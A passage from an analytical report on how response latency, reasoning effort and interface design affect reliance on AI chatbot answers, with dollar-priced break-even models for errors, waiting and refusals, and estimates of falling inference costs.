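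Forcing made little difference to overall accuracy. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% with the simple ones. Since they did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right (about 67% compared with 72%), which suggests that some of them rejected good advice. If both effects held for a more accurate AI, forcing would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. That threshold is close to the 74% for doubts placed at random, although both figures are rough. A developer whose model is right 95% of the time should therefore be wary of adding a pause or an extra click before every answer.

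People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted and liked a design least tended to do best when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings may remove the ones that prevent errors. With the forcing designs, the rate of choosing the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among other people it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

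Source links may work better than expressing doubt or forcing users to think, which both seem to reduce reliance on right answers somewhat. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that links reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. A link makes a suspicion easier to check without making the answer look worse, and a source that supports the answer gives the user a reason to accept it. The researchers caution that broken or worthless links presumably wouldn't help. Explanations had less predictable effects, but people treated contradictions within an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

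Users may also pay less attention to a model's hedges over time, as OpenAI predicted in the GPT-4 system card. Most of these experiments are too short to test this. Kim and colleagues' sessions typically took about 20 minutes, and the meal experiment took about 15. Microsoft advises product teams to test measures against overreliance with their own users, because they can backfire.

### What a wait does to the user

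A slow answer may be more accurate because the model has reasoned or searched. The wait itself can also change how people use an answer, even if the text is the same. It can give them time to think, persuade them that the system has worked hard, or annoy them.

The best evidence that people use a wait to think comes from work on simpler algorithms. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) found that slower responses helped people judge how accurate an algorithm was. Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reported a series of experiments on simple visual recognition tasks. When responses were slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. Interviews suggested that they had used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate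 with the algorithm's. These findings are more encouraging than those on doubts and forced thinking, because reliance moved in the right direction for both good and bad advice.

Those people, like the people who waited 30 seconds in the meal experiment, could look at a picture and form their own estimate while they waited. Someone who has asked a chatbot for the title of Kalai's dissertation has nothing to estimate, so a minute's wait may leave them no better prepared to judge the answer.

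People who wait for a chatbot mostly don't use the time to think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people wrote texts or gave advice with the help of GPT-4o, which began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, only five (about 4%) described using it productively, for instance to reread the instructions. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

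The researchers delayed the AI's answers without giving it more time to think. Yet people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds did, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Those who waited 9 seconds also found the answers more useful than those who waited 2 seconds did. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly, and the experiment did not test whether people accepted more wrong answers. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* raises the concern that people who equate waiting with quality may trust slow systems too much.

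How an answer appears on the screen can matter more than how long it takes. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a visitor asked a question that the same model had answered before, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed the stored one almost at once. Across 265 texts shown both ways, a text won on average 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors also called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared at once. The votes show that people judge an answer's quality partly by how it is delivered, but they don't show whether anyone checked the facts.

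In 324,029 conversations on the same site, answers that already appeared gradually did not win detectably more votes when congestion slowed them. Seeing the work seems to impress people more than a longer wait does.

People trust some other systems less when they respond slowly. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people on tasks such as forecasting sales and students' success. People rated slow predictions from algorithms as less accurate and were less willing to rely on them, but they preferred slow predictions from humans. They thought forecasting was hard for a person and easy for an algorithm, so they took an algorithm's slowness as a sign of difficulty. The effect on perceived accuracy was small in the first two studies. Users of reasoning models may react differently,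 since developers present a long wait as a sign of harder thinking.

In both cases, the wait changes how much people trust an answer but doesn't show whether that answer is right. More trust is partly deserved when the model has used the time to search or catch its own mistakes, but undeserved when a developer adds a pause for effect or when a model without web access reasons for a minute about an obscure fact it never learned.

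Annoyance is the least useful effect of a wait, because it discourages people from using right answers as well as wrong ones. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, about 7% of those who noticed a delay found it frustrating or disruptive, and 14% wondered whether something was wrong with the system. Chen and colleagues found that each doubling of the wait for a first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. Some of those questions would have been idle, but users also ask follow-up questions to find out where a claim came from.

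A delay is therefore most likely to reduce overreliance if users have something to evaluate while they wait. *VArify* (2026) tried this with a system for food scientists, which showed a graph of the evidence it had retrieved and revealed its answer only when the user asked. One participant studied the graph before revealing the answer. Another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the control for revealing the answer. The system also displayed a language model's summary of the evidence, and the researchers worry that readers who trust the summary will inspect the evidence less closely.

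A chatbot that searches the web could do something similar without making anyone wait longer. While working on the dissertation question, it could show the university library's catalogue entry as soon as the search finds it. A user who reads the entry during the remaining half-minute will know the title before the answer arrives, and will notice if the model gets it wrong.

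## When is a slower and more expensive answer worth it?

A developer deciding how long a model should work on an answer has to weigh time and money against mistakes. Zellinger's doctoral thesis, *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (2026), converts all three into dollars so that the developer can add them up. The method comes from a 2025 study he wrote with Matt Thomson.

### Putting everything in dollars

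Zellinger and Thomson define three prices from the point of view of the organization that uses the model.

- The price of error, λE, is what it would pay to avoid one wrong answer.
- The price of latency, λL, is what it would pay to shorten the wait by one second.
- The price of abstention, λA, is what it would pay to avoid one refusal to answer.

The expected loss on a question is then

loss = C + λL × L + λE × e + λA × a,

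where C is the cost of running the model, L is the wait in seconds, e is the chance of a wrong answer and a is the chance that the model declines. The best model for a given use is the one with the lowest expected loss.

The costs of errors and delays vary widely between uses. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that when a hospital uses a model to take medical notes, an error probably costs more than $100 and a minute's delay perhaps $1. In an online shop's search box, an error might cost only $1, but every extra tenth of a second drives customers away.

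If a fast and a slow model both answer every question, their losses are equal when the price of error is

(extra running cost + λL × extra seconds) / reduction in the chance of error.

The slow answer is worth it when an error costs more than this break-even price. If the slow model is no more accurate than the fast one, its answer is not worth it, however much an error costs.

By the same reasoning, a model should decline to answer when the cost of a refusal is less than the cost of an error multiplied by the chance of one, ignoring the small cost of running the model. If an error costs $100 and a refusal costs $5, the model should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%.

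### The price of a wrong diagnosis

The price of an error is hard to observe, so Zellinger and Thomson show how a hospital might use four figures to estimate it from malpractice lawsuits.

1. A successful lawsuit costs about $500,000 on average.
2. A doctor has a 7.4% chance of facing a claim in any year, or about one claim every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, that is one claim per 100,000 diagnoses.
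3. Two-thirds of claims follow a genuine medical error.
4. About 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong.

In 100,000 diagnoses there are therefore 1,000 errors, which lead to two-thirds of a lawsuit on average. Each error has a 1 in 1,500 chance of ending in a lawsuit, and $500,000 divided by 1,500 is about $333. (The same passage first gives the price as about $1,000, which the calculation doesn't support.)

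The result depends heavily on rough inputs. If 1 diagnosis in 20 were wrong, the estimated cost of an error would fall from $333 to $67, because the same lawsuits would be spread over more errors. The $333 also probably overstates what the hospital pays out per error, because the 7.4% is the risk of facing a claim, and failed claims lead to no payout.

### Six models and 500 hard problems

Zellinger and Thomson tested the framework on MATH, a set of mathematics questions graded by difficulty. They gave three reasoning models and three non-reasoning models 500 problems with numerical answers from each of three difficulty levels. They told the non-reasoning models to work step by step, so even the "fast" answers included some working.

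On the 500 hardest problems, Llama 3.1 405B got 30.6% wrong, Llama 3.3 70B 24.0% and GPT-4.1 22.0%. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 got 5.8% wrong, o3 3.8% and Qwen3 235B 2.8%, but these models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

The study's abstract and results give different break-even prices for an error when waiting costs nothing. According to the abstract, reasoning models are the better choice once an error costs more than $0.01. The results put the threshold at $0.20 for problems of medium difficulty and $0.14 for the hardest. The error rates support the higher figures. On the hardest problems, the average error rate was 25.5% without reasoning and 4.1% with it, a gap of 21.4 percentage points. A break-even price of $0.14 therefore means that reasoning added about three cents to the cost of each question. A break-even price of $0.01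 would mean it added only about a fifth of a cent, which is too little for models that, according to the study, cost between one and ten cents per question.

Even $0.20 is a low cost for a mistake. A wrong answer costs more than that if somebody who earns over $2.40 an hour has to redo a five-minute task because of it.

Waiting time greatly raises the price of error above which a slower, more expensive answer is worth it. The table shows this threshold for each choice. The last column compares a large model used alone with a cascade, which uses the large model only when a smaller model's answer is uncertain.

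| Value of the user's time | Reasoning beats no reasoning above | Large model alone beats a cascade above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.14 to $0.20 | $0.10 |
| $30 an hour | | $10 |
| $300 an hour | $10 | |
| $600 an hour | $100 | $1,000 |

These figures are orders of magnitude, because the researchers varied the price of error in steps of ten once they included the cost of waiting. The study's introduction gives $10 instead of $100 for the reasoning models when waiting is priced at $600 an hour.

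One cascade did much better than the table suggests. When Llama 3.1 405B answered first and passed the questions it was unsure about to Qwen3, the pair beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, even when each error cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was the least accurate of the six models but the best of the three small models at judging its own answers. Suppose a first model gets 30% of questions wrong and passes 40% of all questions to a second model that gets 3% wrong. The cascade's error rate is about 19% if those questions are picked at random, but about 7% if they include four-fifths of the first model's mistakes.

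This result is fragile, though. The researchers tested the cascades on only 250 problems. Qwen3's error rate implies about seven mistakes on that many problems, so one or two answers could change which system does best when the price of error is high. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have made its judgment of its own work look better than it was. The researchers think this effect was small because the grader could see the correct answer.

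Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organizations automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, because running it costs little compared with its mistakes. Howell, Christian and colleagues had reached a similar result in *The economic trade-offs of large language models* (2023) for one company's customer service, where more usable suggested replies could make up for much higher running costs.

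Several cheap answers may be better value than one expensive answer when a task splits into small steps and voting can correct the mistakes in each. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated the cost of solving a puzzle with more than a million moves by sampling a model repeatedly at each move and taking a vote. Among the commercial models compared, o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, but the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest expected cost.

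### A trivia question, a drug dose and an overnight report

The following example uses illustrative numbers. A fast answer costs $0.002, takes 3 seconds and is wrong 10% of the time. A slow answer costs $0.04, takes 45 seconds and is wrong 5% of the time. The user's time is worth $30 an hour.

The slow answer costs $0.038 more and takes another 42 seconds of the user's time, worth $0.35. It lowers the chance of an error by 5 percentage points. It is therefore worth it if an error would cost more than $0.388 / 0.05, or about $7.76. If nobody is waiting for the answer, the threshold is $0.038 / 0.05, or $0.76.

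| | Price of error | Expected loss, fast answer | Expected loss, slow answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question | $0.10 | $0.04 | $0.42 |
| Drug dose | $333 | $33.33 | $17.07 |
| Overnight report, nobody waiting | $60 | $6.00 | $3.04 |

For the trivia question, the slow answer prevents half a cent of expected harm and uses 35 cents' worth of the user's time. Even if nobody were waiting, the slow answer would not be worth the extra computation.

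If we assume that an error in the drug dose example costs $333, the figure for a diagnostic error, the slow answer is clearly better. The fast one would be better only if the user's time were worth more than about $1,400 an hour. But a slow answer that is wrong 5% of the time still has an expected loss of about $17. If the model declined and the user spent ten minutes phoning a pharmacist, the loss would be about $5 plus the cost of any mistake by the pharmacist. So the slow answer probably shouldn't be the user's only source.

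The $60 for the report assumes that a mistake takes someone two hours to fix. A real report needs far more tokens than a short answer. If both versions cost a hundred times as much as in the example, the break-even price rises from $0.76 to $76, above the $60, and the slow version is no longer worthwhile. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that errors in a long answer tend to occur together. One misread constraint can therefore mean redoing the whole report.

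The assumed 45-second wait is realistic for a reasoning model. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) estimates an average of about 73 seconds for full reasoning and 16.5 seconds for shortened reasoning, across 35 combinations of models and tests. With a 73-second wait, the break-even price in the example would be about $12.

Each further increase in reasoning has its own break-even point. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) found that more reasoning generally improves accuracy, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and that accuracy levels off sooner on school arithmetic than on competition mathematics. If another 45 seconds and $0.04 reduced the error rate from 5% to 4%, the extra reasoning would be worth it only if an error cost more than $41.50, over five times the first threshold.

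### Newer models and other kinds of question

Zellinger and Thomson used models and prices from June 2025, and developers have since replaced most of those models. Newer studies test parts of the framework on different tasks but don't repeat the experiment.

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 1,200 simulated decisions about laboratory samples. With thinking on, the average loss from poor decisions fell from 0.268 to 0.057, where 1 is the value of accepting a good sample. The cost per decision rose from $0.00031 to $0.00055. If the delay doesn't matter, thinking is therefore worth its extra cost once a good sample is worth more than about a tenth of a cent. Higher effort settings cost more but brought no detectable improvement.

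Mathematics problems can overstate the benefits of reasoning in one respect, because they all have an answer. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) included 7,500 questions that a model should answer and 7,500 that it should decline or query, for example because they lack information or rest on a false premise. They also gave each question its own penalty for error. To set these penalties, they had language models compare questions in groups of four and pick the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm.

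In their scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and a needless refusal loses R points. When a question is answerable, a model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is at least (L − R) / (1 + L). If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a refusal loses none, the threshold is 90%, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and his co-authors proposed. If a needless refusal loses 2 points, the threshold falls to 70%.

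When Lei and colleagues switched on thinking in four models, all four correctly answered more of the answerable questions, by 7 to 18 percentage points. But they also tried to answer more questions that they should have declined. The overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, improved clearly only for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 0.699 to 0.732. It barely changed for two models and fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5. Thinking therefore brought little or no benefit for three of the four models, even though the score ignores the extra tokens and time. Ordinary users presumably ask a much smaller share of unanswerable questions than the test contains, which would make thinking look better.

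Reasoning also helps less with recalling facts than with mathematics. On SimpleQA, the error rates of GPT-5's fast and reasoning models were 7 percentage points apart, compared with 21 in the mathematics study. If reasoning added the same three cents per question, the break-even price would be about $0.43 instead of $0.14. For an obscure fact that the model never learned, there may be no break-even price.

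### When a late answer is worthless

Putting a fixed price on each second of waiting treats the thirtieth second as no worse than the third. This is reasonable for someone sitting at a screen but not for someone with a deadline. If a parent needs to know how much adrenaline to give a child in anaphylactic shock, a 3-second wait does little harm, but the child may die if the answer takes 45 seconds.

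Deadlines can also make averages misleading. In a second experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues set a limit of 2.1 seconds for each of Haiku's decisions and rejected the sample if the answer came late. When Haiku used thinking, its late answers were worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time, because it tended to think longest about the cases where thinking helped most. Multiplying the share of answers that arrived on time by the average value of an answer therefore overestimated the benefit of thinking by about a factor of two. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed the overestimate, but did not confirm whether Haiku did better overall with or without thinking.

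Response times also depend on how busy the system is. When the researchers ran a small model on a single chip and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the share of answers generated with thinking that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. A developer who measures response times when few people are using the system may underestimate how long answers take at busy times.

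### When the developer doesn't know the stakes

The three examples above depend on somebody knowing how serious an error would be. A hospital can estimate this for its own software, but it is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, which receives questions about recipes, homework and medicines. The same question about the maximum dose of ibuprofen may come from a student writing an essay or from someone about to take the drug.

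Setting one speed for everyone works badly when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose an error costs $333 on 1% of questions and $0.50 on the others, and the developer can choose between the fast and slow answers in the example. The average cost of an error is about $3.83, below the break-even cost of $7.76, so the fast answer is the better default. Compared with giving everyone the fast answer, giving everyone the slow one would increase the total loss by about $197 per 1,000 questions, while using the slow answer only for the ten high-stakes questions would reduce the loss by about $163.

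The developer would still save about $112 if a classifier found only eight of those ten questions and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Missing a high-stakes question costs about $16 in this example, while an unnecessary wait costs about 36 cents, so the classifier should flag a question even if it is probably harmless.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that routers should weigh the consequences of a mistake as well as its probability. They imagine an assistant that has to reword a meeting note, look up a supplier's current return policy and decide whether to carry out an action on a customer's account. A small model can reword the note. Looking up the return policy requires fresh evidence, and the account action may need a separate check or a person's approval, even if it looks easy.

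Letting users choose the speed solves part of the problem, because they usually know how much a mistake would matter, but they are less likely to know how probable one is. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of models that are good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at similar ones, finds that paying for reasoning is most valuable on tasks that are hard for the model. It also finds that users get the full value only if they can tell which tasks those are. A chatbot could offer a slower answer when its uncertainty is high and let the user decide whether the question is important enough to justify it.

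### Rare disasters and repeated errors

The average cost of an error can hide the mistakes that matter most. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), a study of AI systems that choose between contracts for buyers, notes that ordinary accuracy scores treat a slightly worse choice and a disastrous one alike. Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and each error costs $1. Another is wrong only 5% of the time, but one answer in 1,000 contains an error that costs $1,000, while its other errors cost $1 each. The more accurate model has an expected loss of about $1.05 per question, compared with $0.10 for the other. A test of 1,000 questions would also have a 37% chance of including no $1,000 errors.

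The framework can handle this if the developer gives each kind of error its own probability and price. Abbas and colleagues would put a dollar value on a refund issued by mistake, but they object to pricing severe harms such as dangerous clinical advice and would set a maximum probability for them instead. The developer first rules out every system that exceeds a limit and then chooses the best of the rest, so saving time cannot make up for too high a risk of severe harm.

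A limit on errors still implies a price for each one. If meeting the limit adds $1 to the cost of each question and prevents one severe error in 10,000 questions, the developer pays $10,000 to prevent each error. Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, choosing the right prices leads to the same systems as choosing the right limits, but the two approaches diverge when costs change. If preventing errors becomes cheaper, a developer with a fixed price per error will prevent more of them, while one with a fixed limit has no reason to go beyond it. Limits on rare harms are also hard to verify. To be 95% sure that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 questions, a developer would need about 300,000 test questions with no failures.

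The framework may underestimate the harm from errors that a model repeats to many people. Suppose a million people ask the same question about a medicine, and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 50,000 people will get a wrong answer. If the model gives everyone the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all million will get a wrong one. The expected number is 50,000 in both cases, so the framework assigns them the same loss. That is correct only if harm grows in proportion to the number of people affected. It may grow faster, for instance if the patients overwhelm hospitals or if people who have all heard the same falsehood take one another's agreement as confirmation.

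An accurate answer costs less per person when many people ask the same question. If a million people ask it, the developer could spend $100 researching the answer once and then give it to everyone immediately, at a cost of a hundredth of a cent per person. This works only if people ask the question in nearly the same form and the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

A second model may not catch the first model's mistake, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at cases where one model had confidently misjudged a text. Language models that judged the same texts repeated its wrong verdict about 96% of the time. The answer key may be wrong in some of these cases, but a developer who pays for a second opinion can't assume the two models' errors are independent.

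### Whose loss counts

Many business calculations count only the cost of redoing a task when a model makes an error, which can understate the cost when users overrely on the model and miss its errors. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for companies adopting language models, assumes that staff detect every wrong answer and redo the work by hand. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people who saw the chatbot's answers without any warning caught about a third of its errors. At that rate, if redoing a task costs $2.50 and an undetected error costs $50, the average error costs about $34.

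The people harmed may also be different from those who choose the model. The $333 estimate includes only the medical provider's lawsuit costs. By the same arithmetic, 1,499 of every 1,500 misdiagnosed patients never sue, and the estimate includes nothing for their injuries.

Leaving out harm to patients doesn't change the choice between the fast and slow answers in the example, because $333 is far above $7.76. It does matter for more expensive safeguards. Suppose a doctor could check each slow answer about a drug dose for $30 and would catch half of the remaining errors. Checking 100 answers would cost $3,000 and prevent 2.5 errors, so the break-even price is $1,200 per error. A hospital that counted only its lawsuits would skip the check, but it would pay for the check if it put the average harm to a patient at $10,000.

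## How do falling inference costs change the calculation?

Inference has become much cheaper since 2023, so a careful answer that isn't worth its cost this year may be worth it next year. But a slow answer also takes up the user's time, which doesn't become less valuable as inference prices fall.

### How fast prices are falling

In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that reach a given test score. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and got 33% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions on PhD-level science. By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 got 53% right at $0.12 per million. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Miessler's *What Happens When AI Stops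 Being Artificially Cheap* cites an Epoch AI figure of 200-fold a year for the period after January 2024.

The price per token can mislead because newer models often write more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold a year on competition mathematics, which they summarize as 5- to 10-fold a year. They had too few models on a software engineering test to be confident that the price had fallen at all. Their analysis differs from Epoch AI's in that it counts tokens, includes far more models and leaves out the early period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

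Epoch AI's newer estimate also accounts for the number of tokens used. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of an o3 model scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) calls this a roughly 725-fold decline. That is more than 80-fold a year, compared with 13-fold across the five tests, so the example is far from typical.

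The decline also slows over time. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, Epoch AI's rate of decline starts at 66% a quarter and drops to 32% after two years, or from about 75-fold a year to about 5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Questions that cheap models can already answer may therefore get cheaper much more slowly than the headline rates.

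Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a far smaller fall in prices. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from public test scores, then estimated how the price per token changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model, so the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

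The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score, which a single cheap model can reduce, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. But even the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by only about 37% to 57% a year. Zhu's main index also omits any savings from models that need fewer tokens. When Zhu priced completed tasks, the data did not establish any decline. That doesn't refute the 13-fold figure, because Zhu had token counts from only one point in time, and for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

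Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. For each estimate, the table shows how long prices would take to fall tenfold if the trend continued.

| Study | What it prices | Rate of decline | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Tokens, for a given test score | 50-fold a year (median) | 7 months |
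| Roodman | A given test score | 13-fold a year | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given test score | 5- to 10-fold a year | 12 to 17 months |
| Du | Tokens, by price tier | Half every 1.10 to 1.55 years | 3.7 to 5.1 years |
| Zhu | Tokens, for a given capability | 40% a year | 4.5 years |

The estimates by Roodman and by Gundlach and colleagues are the most relevant to a developer deciding whether to pay for careful answers, because they concern the cost of an answer at a given accuracy. These estimates may be too optimistic, though. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on tests without improving them equally on real tasks. None of these studies tracks the cost of achieving a given hallucination rate in ordinary conversations.

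Customers' bills also depend on which models they choose. Fortune (2026), citing the corporate spending platform Ramp, reported that the price American businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. The share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from 53% to 45% in about a month, so some of the saving presumably came from switching to cheaper models. Top models still cost much more. Xataka gives $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Claude Opus 5.5, half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

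### The example at a tenth of the price

In the earlier example, a slow answer was worthwhile if an error would cost more than $7.76. If inference became ten times cheaper, the extra running cost would fall from $0.038 to $0.0038, but the user's extra 42 seconds would still be worth $0.35. With the same 5-percentage-point drop in the chance of an error, the break-even cost of an error would be ($0.0038 + $0.35) / 0.05, or $7.08. The table also shows the break-even cost if the slow answer takes 10 seconds instead of 45.

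| Price of inference | Slow answer in 45 seconds | Slow answer in 10 seconds | Nobody waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | $7.76 | $1.93 | $0.76 |
| Ten times cheaper | $7.08 | $1.24 | $0.08 |
| Free | $7.00 | $1.17 | $0 |

Making inference free would lower the first threshold by only a tenth. Responding about four seconds sooner would help a waiting user as much as making inference ten times cheaper.

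Cheaper inference makes far more difference when nobody is waiting. A slow answer to the trivia question would become worthwhile as background work, even though an error there costs only $0.10. The careful version of the long overnight report would also become worthwhile, because its break-even price would fall from $76 to $7.60, well below the $60 cost of a mistake. Developers should use cheaper computation first for work such as reviewing code overnight or checking database entries.

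In a live conversation, cheaper computation helps if it runs in parallel. Suppose a chatbot checks its $0.002 fast answer by drawing ten extra samples, which adds $0.02 to the cost and one second to the wait, and this prevents two errors in every 100 answers. Counting the cost of the wait but ignoring false alarms, the check is worthwhile if an error costs more than $1.42. If inference were ten times cheaper, that threshold would fall to $0.52.

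A chatbot could also show the fast answer immediately, work on the slow one while the user reads, and add a correction if the two disagree. Nobody has to wait, but some users will act on the fast answer before the correction arrives. If that happens with half of the errors, the break-even price is $1.52 at the original inference price and $0.15 at a tenth of it. Both are far below the break-even price for a user who has to wait 45 seconds. This approach works better for an essay than for a spoken answer to someone who is driving.

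Better models complicate the calculation because they make fast answers more accurate. Suppose that by the time inference is ten times cheaper, the fast answer is wrong 2% of the time and the slow one 1%. The slow answer then prevents only one error in 100, and its break-even price for a waiting user rises to about $35. If nobody is waiting, the break-even price is $0.38, half the original $0.76. Over time, making a user wait could become harder to justify even as checking in the background becomes easier to justify.

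### Making answers arrive sooner

If the user's time is most of the cost, a developer gains more from speed than from lower prices. In the dissertation example, Astra wrote 5,000 tokens in about a minute, or roughly 80 tokens a second. Writing them in 10 seconds would require 500 tokens a second.

To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so its speed depends on how fast it can read them as well as how fast it can do arithmetic. A developer can process many users' requests together so that they share each reading. That makes every answer cheaper, but each user's tokens usually arrive more slowly. The same chips can therefore provide faster service at a higher price. Gundlach and colleagues used prices from the cheapest provider of each model, so their trend doesn't show that fast service has become cheaper at the same rate.

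Better hardware can ease this trade-off. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor designed for generating tokens, points out that every token in a longer chain of reasoning adds to the user's wait. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But developers can use the extra capacity to serve more people instead of speeding up answers.

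Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the quality of the answer. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes little longer than writing a single token. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then adds one of its own. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of passing, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per step on average instead of one. The actual speedup is smaller because drafting also takes time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists the technique among improvements that have lowered the cost of each token, so current waiting times probably already reflect some of the speedup.

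Some customers can pay for speed. OpenAI's fast mode for Astra offers up to twice the speed for twice the price. At that maximum, the slow answer in the example would cost $0.08 and take 22.5 seconds, if generation accounts for the whole wait. The break-even price of an error would fall from $7.76 to $4.81. The customer would pay four cents more to save 22.5 seconds, which is worthwhile if the user's time is worth more than $6.40 an hour. This user therefore gains more from paying double for twice the speed than from a tenfold price cut at the same speed.

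A model that needs fewer tokens saves money and time. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low reasoning effort. The cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. But if both models wrote at the same speed, the wait would have fallen by almost 90%, for example from 45 seconds to about five.

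A lower price per answer can therefore mean a much shorter wait or no change in the wait. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a paper on AI models that control robots, separates the two parts of the cost by reporting token counts alongside prices. If developers published token counts, prices and generation speeds for their chatbots, it would be much easier to tell whether careful answers are becoming practical in conversation.

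Faster generation shortens only the time a chatbot spends writing. If it spends 20 seconds searching the web and 25 seconds writing its answer, doubling its writing speed saves 12.5 of the 45 seconds. Running several searches at once would save more.

### Where the savings go

Developers can use the savings from cheaper inference for purposes other than accuracy, such as lowering prices, serving more people, or letting the model take on longer tasks. They can also let the model reason for longer, but this sometimes improves accuracy very little.

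*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost when models reasoned before answering. Raising GPT-5.5's effort one setting above "high" on GPQA Diamond increased that share from 76.7% to 85.5%. If other costs stayed the same, the model wrote almost 80% more reasoning. Across the models in the study, higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly.

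Developers have nevertheless spent heavily to get better results from their best models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a fixed test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the price of any given score was falling. They associate roughly half of the models' progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending on inference, but spending mattered much less on mathematics and software engineering tests. Some of the savings therefore go towards accuracy, but mainly on questions that earlier models could not answer, which does little for someone who asks a free chatbot a simple factual question, such as a person's birthday.

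Bills are also rising because models are taking on longer tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, separates spending more computation on the same task from taking on larger tasks. Writing a whole program uses more tokens than correcting one line, even if the model checks each line no more carefully than before. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer.

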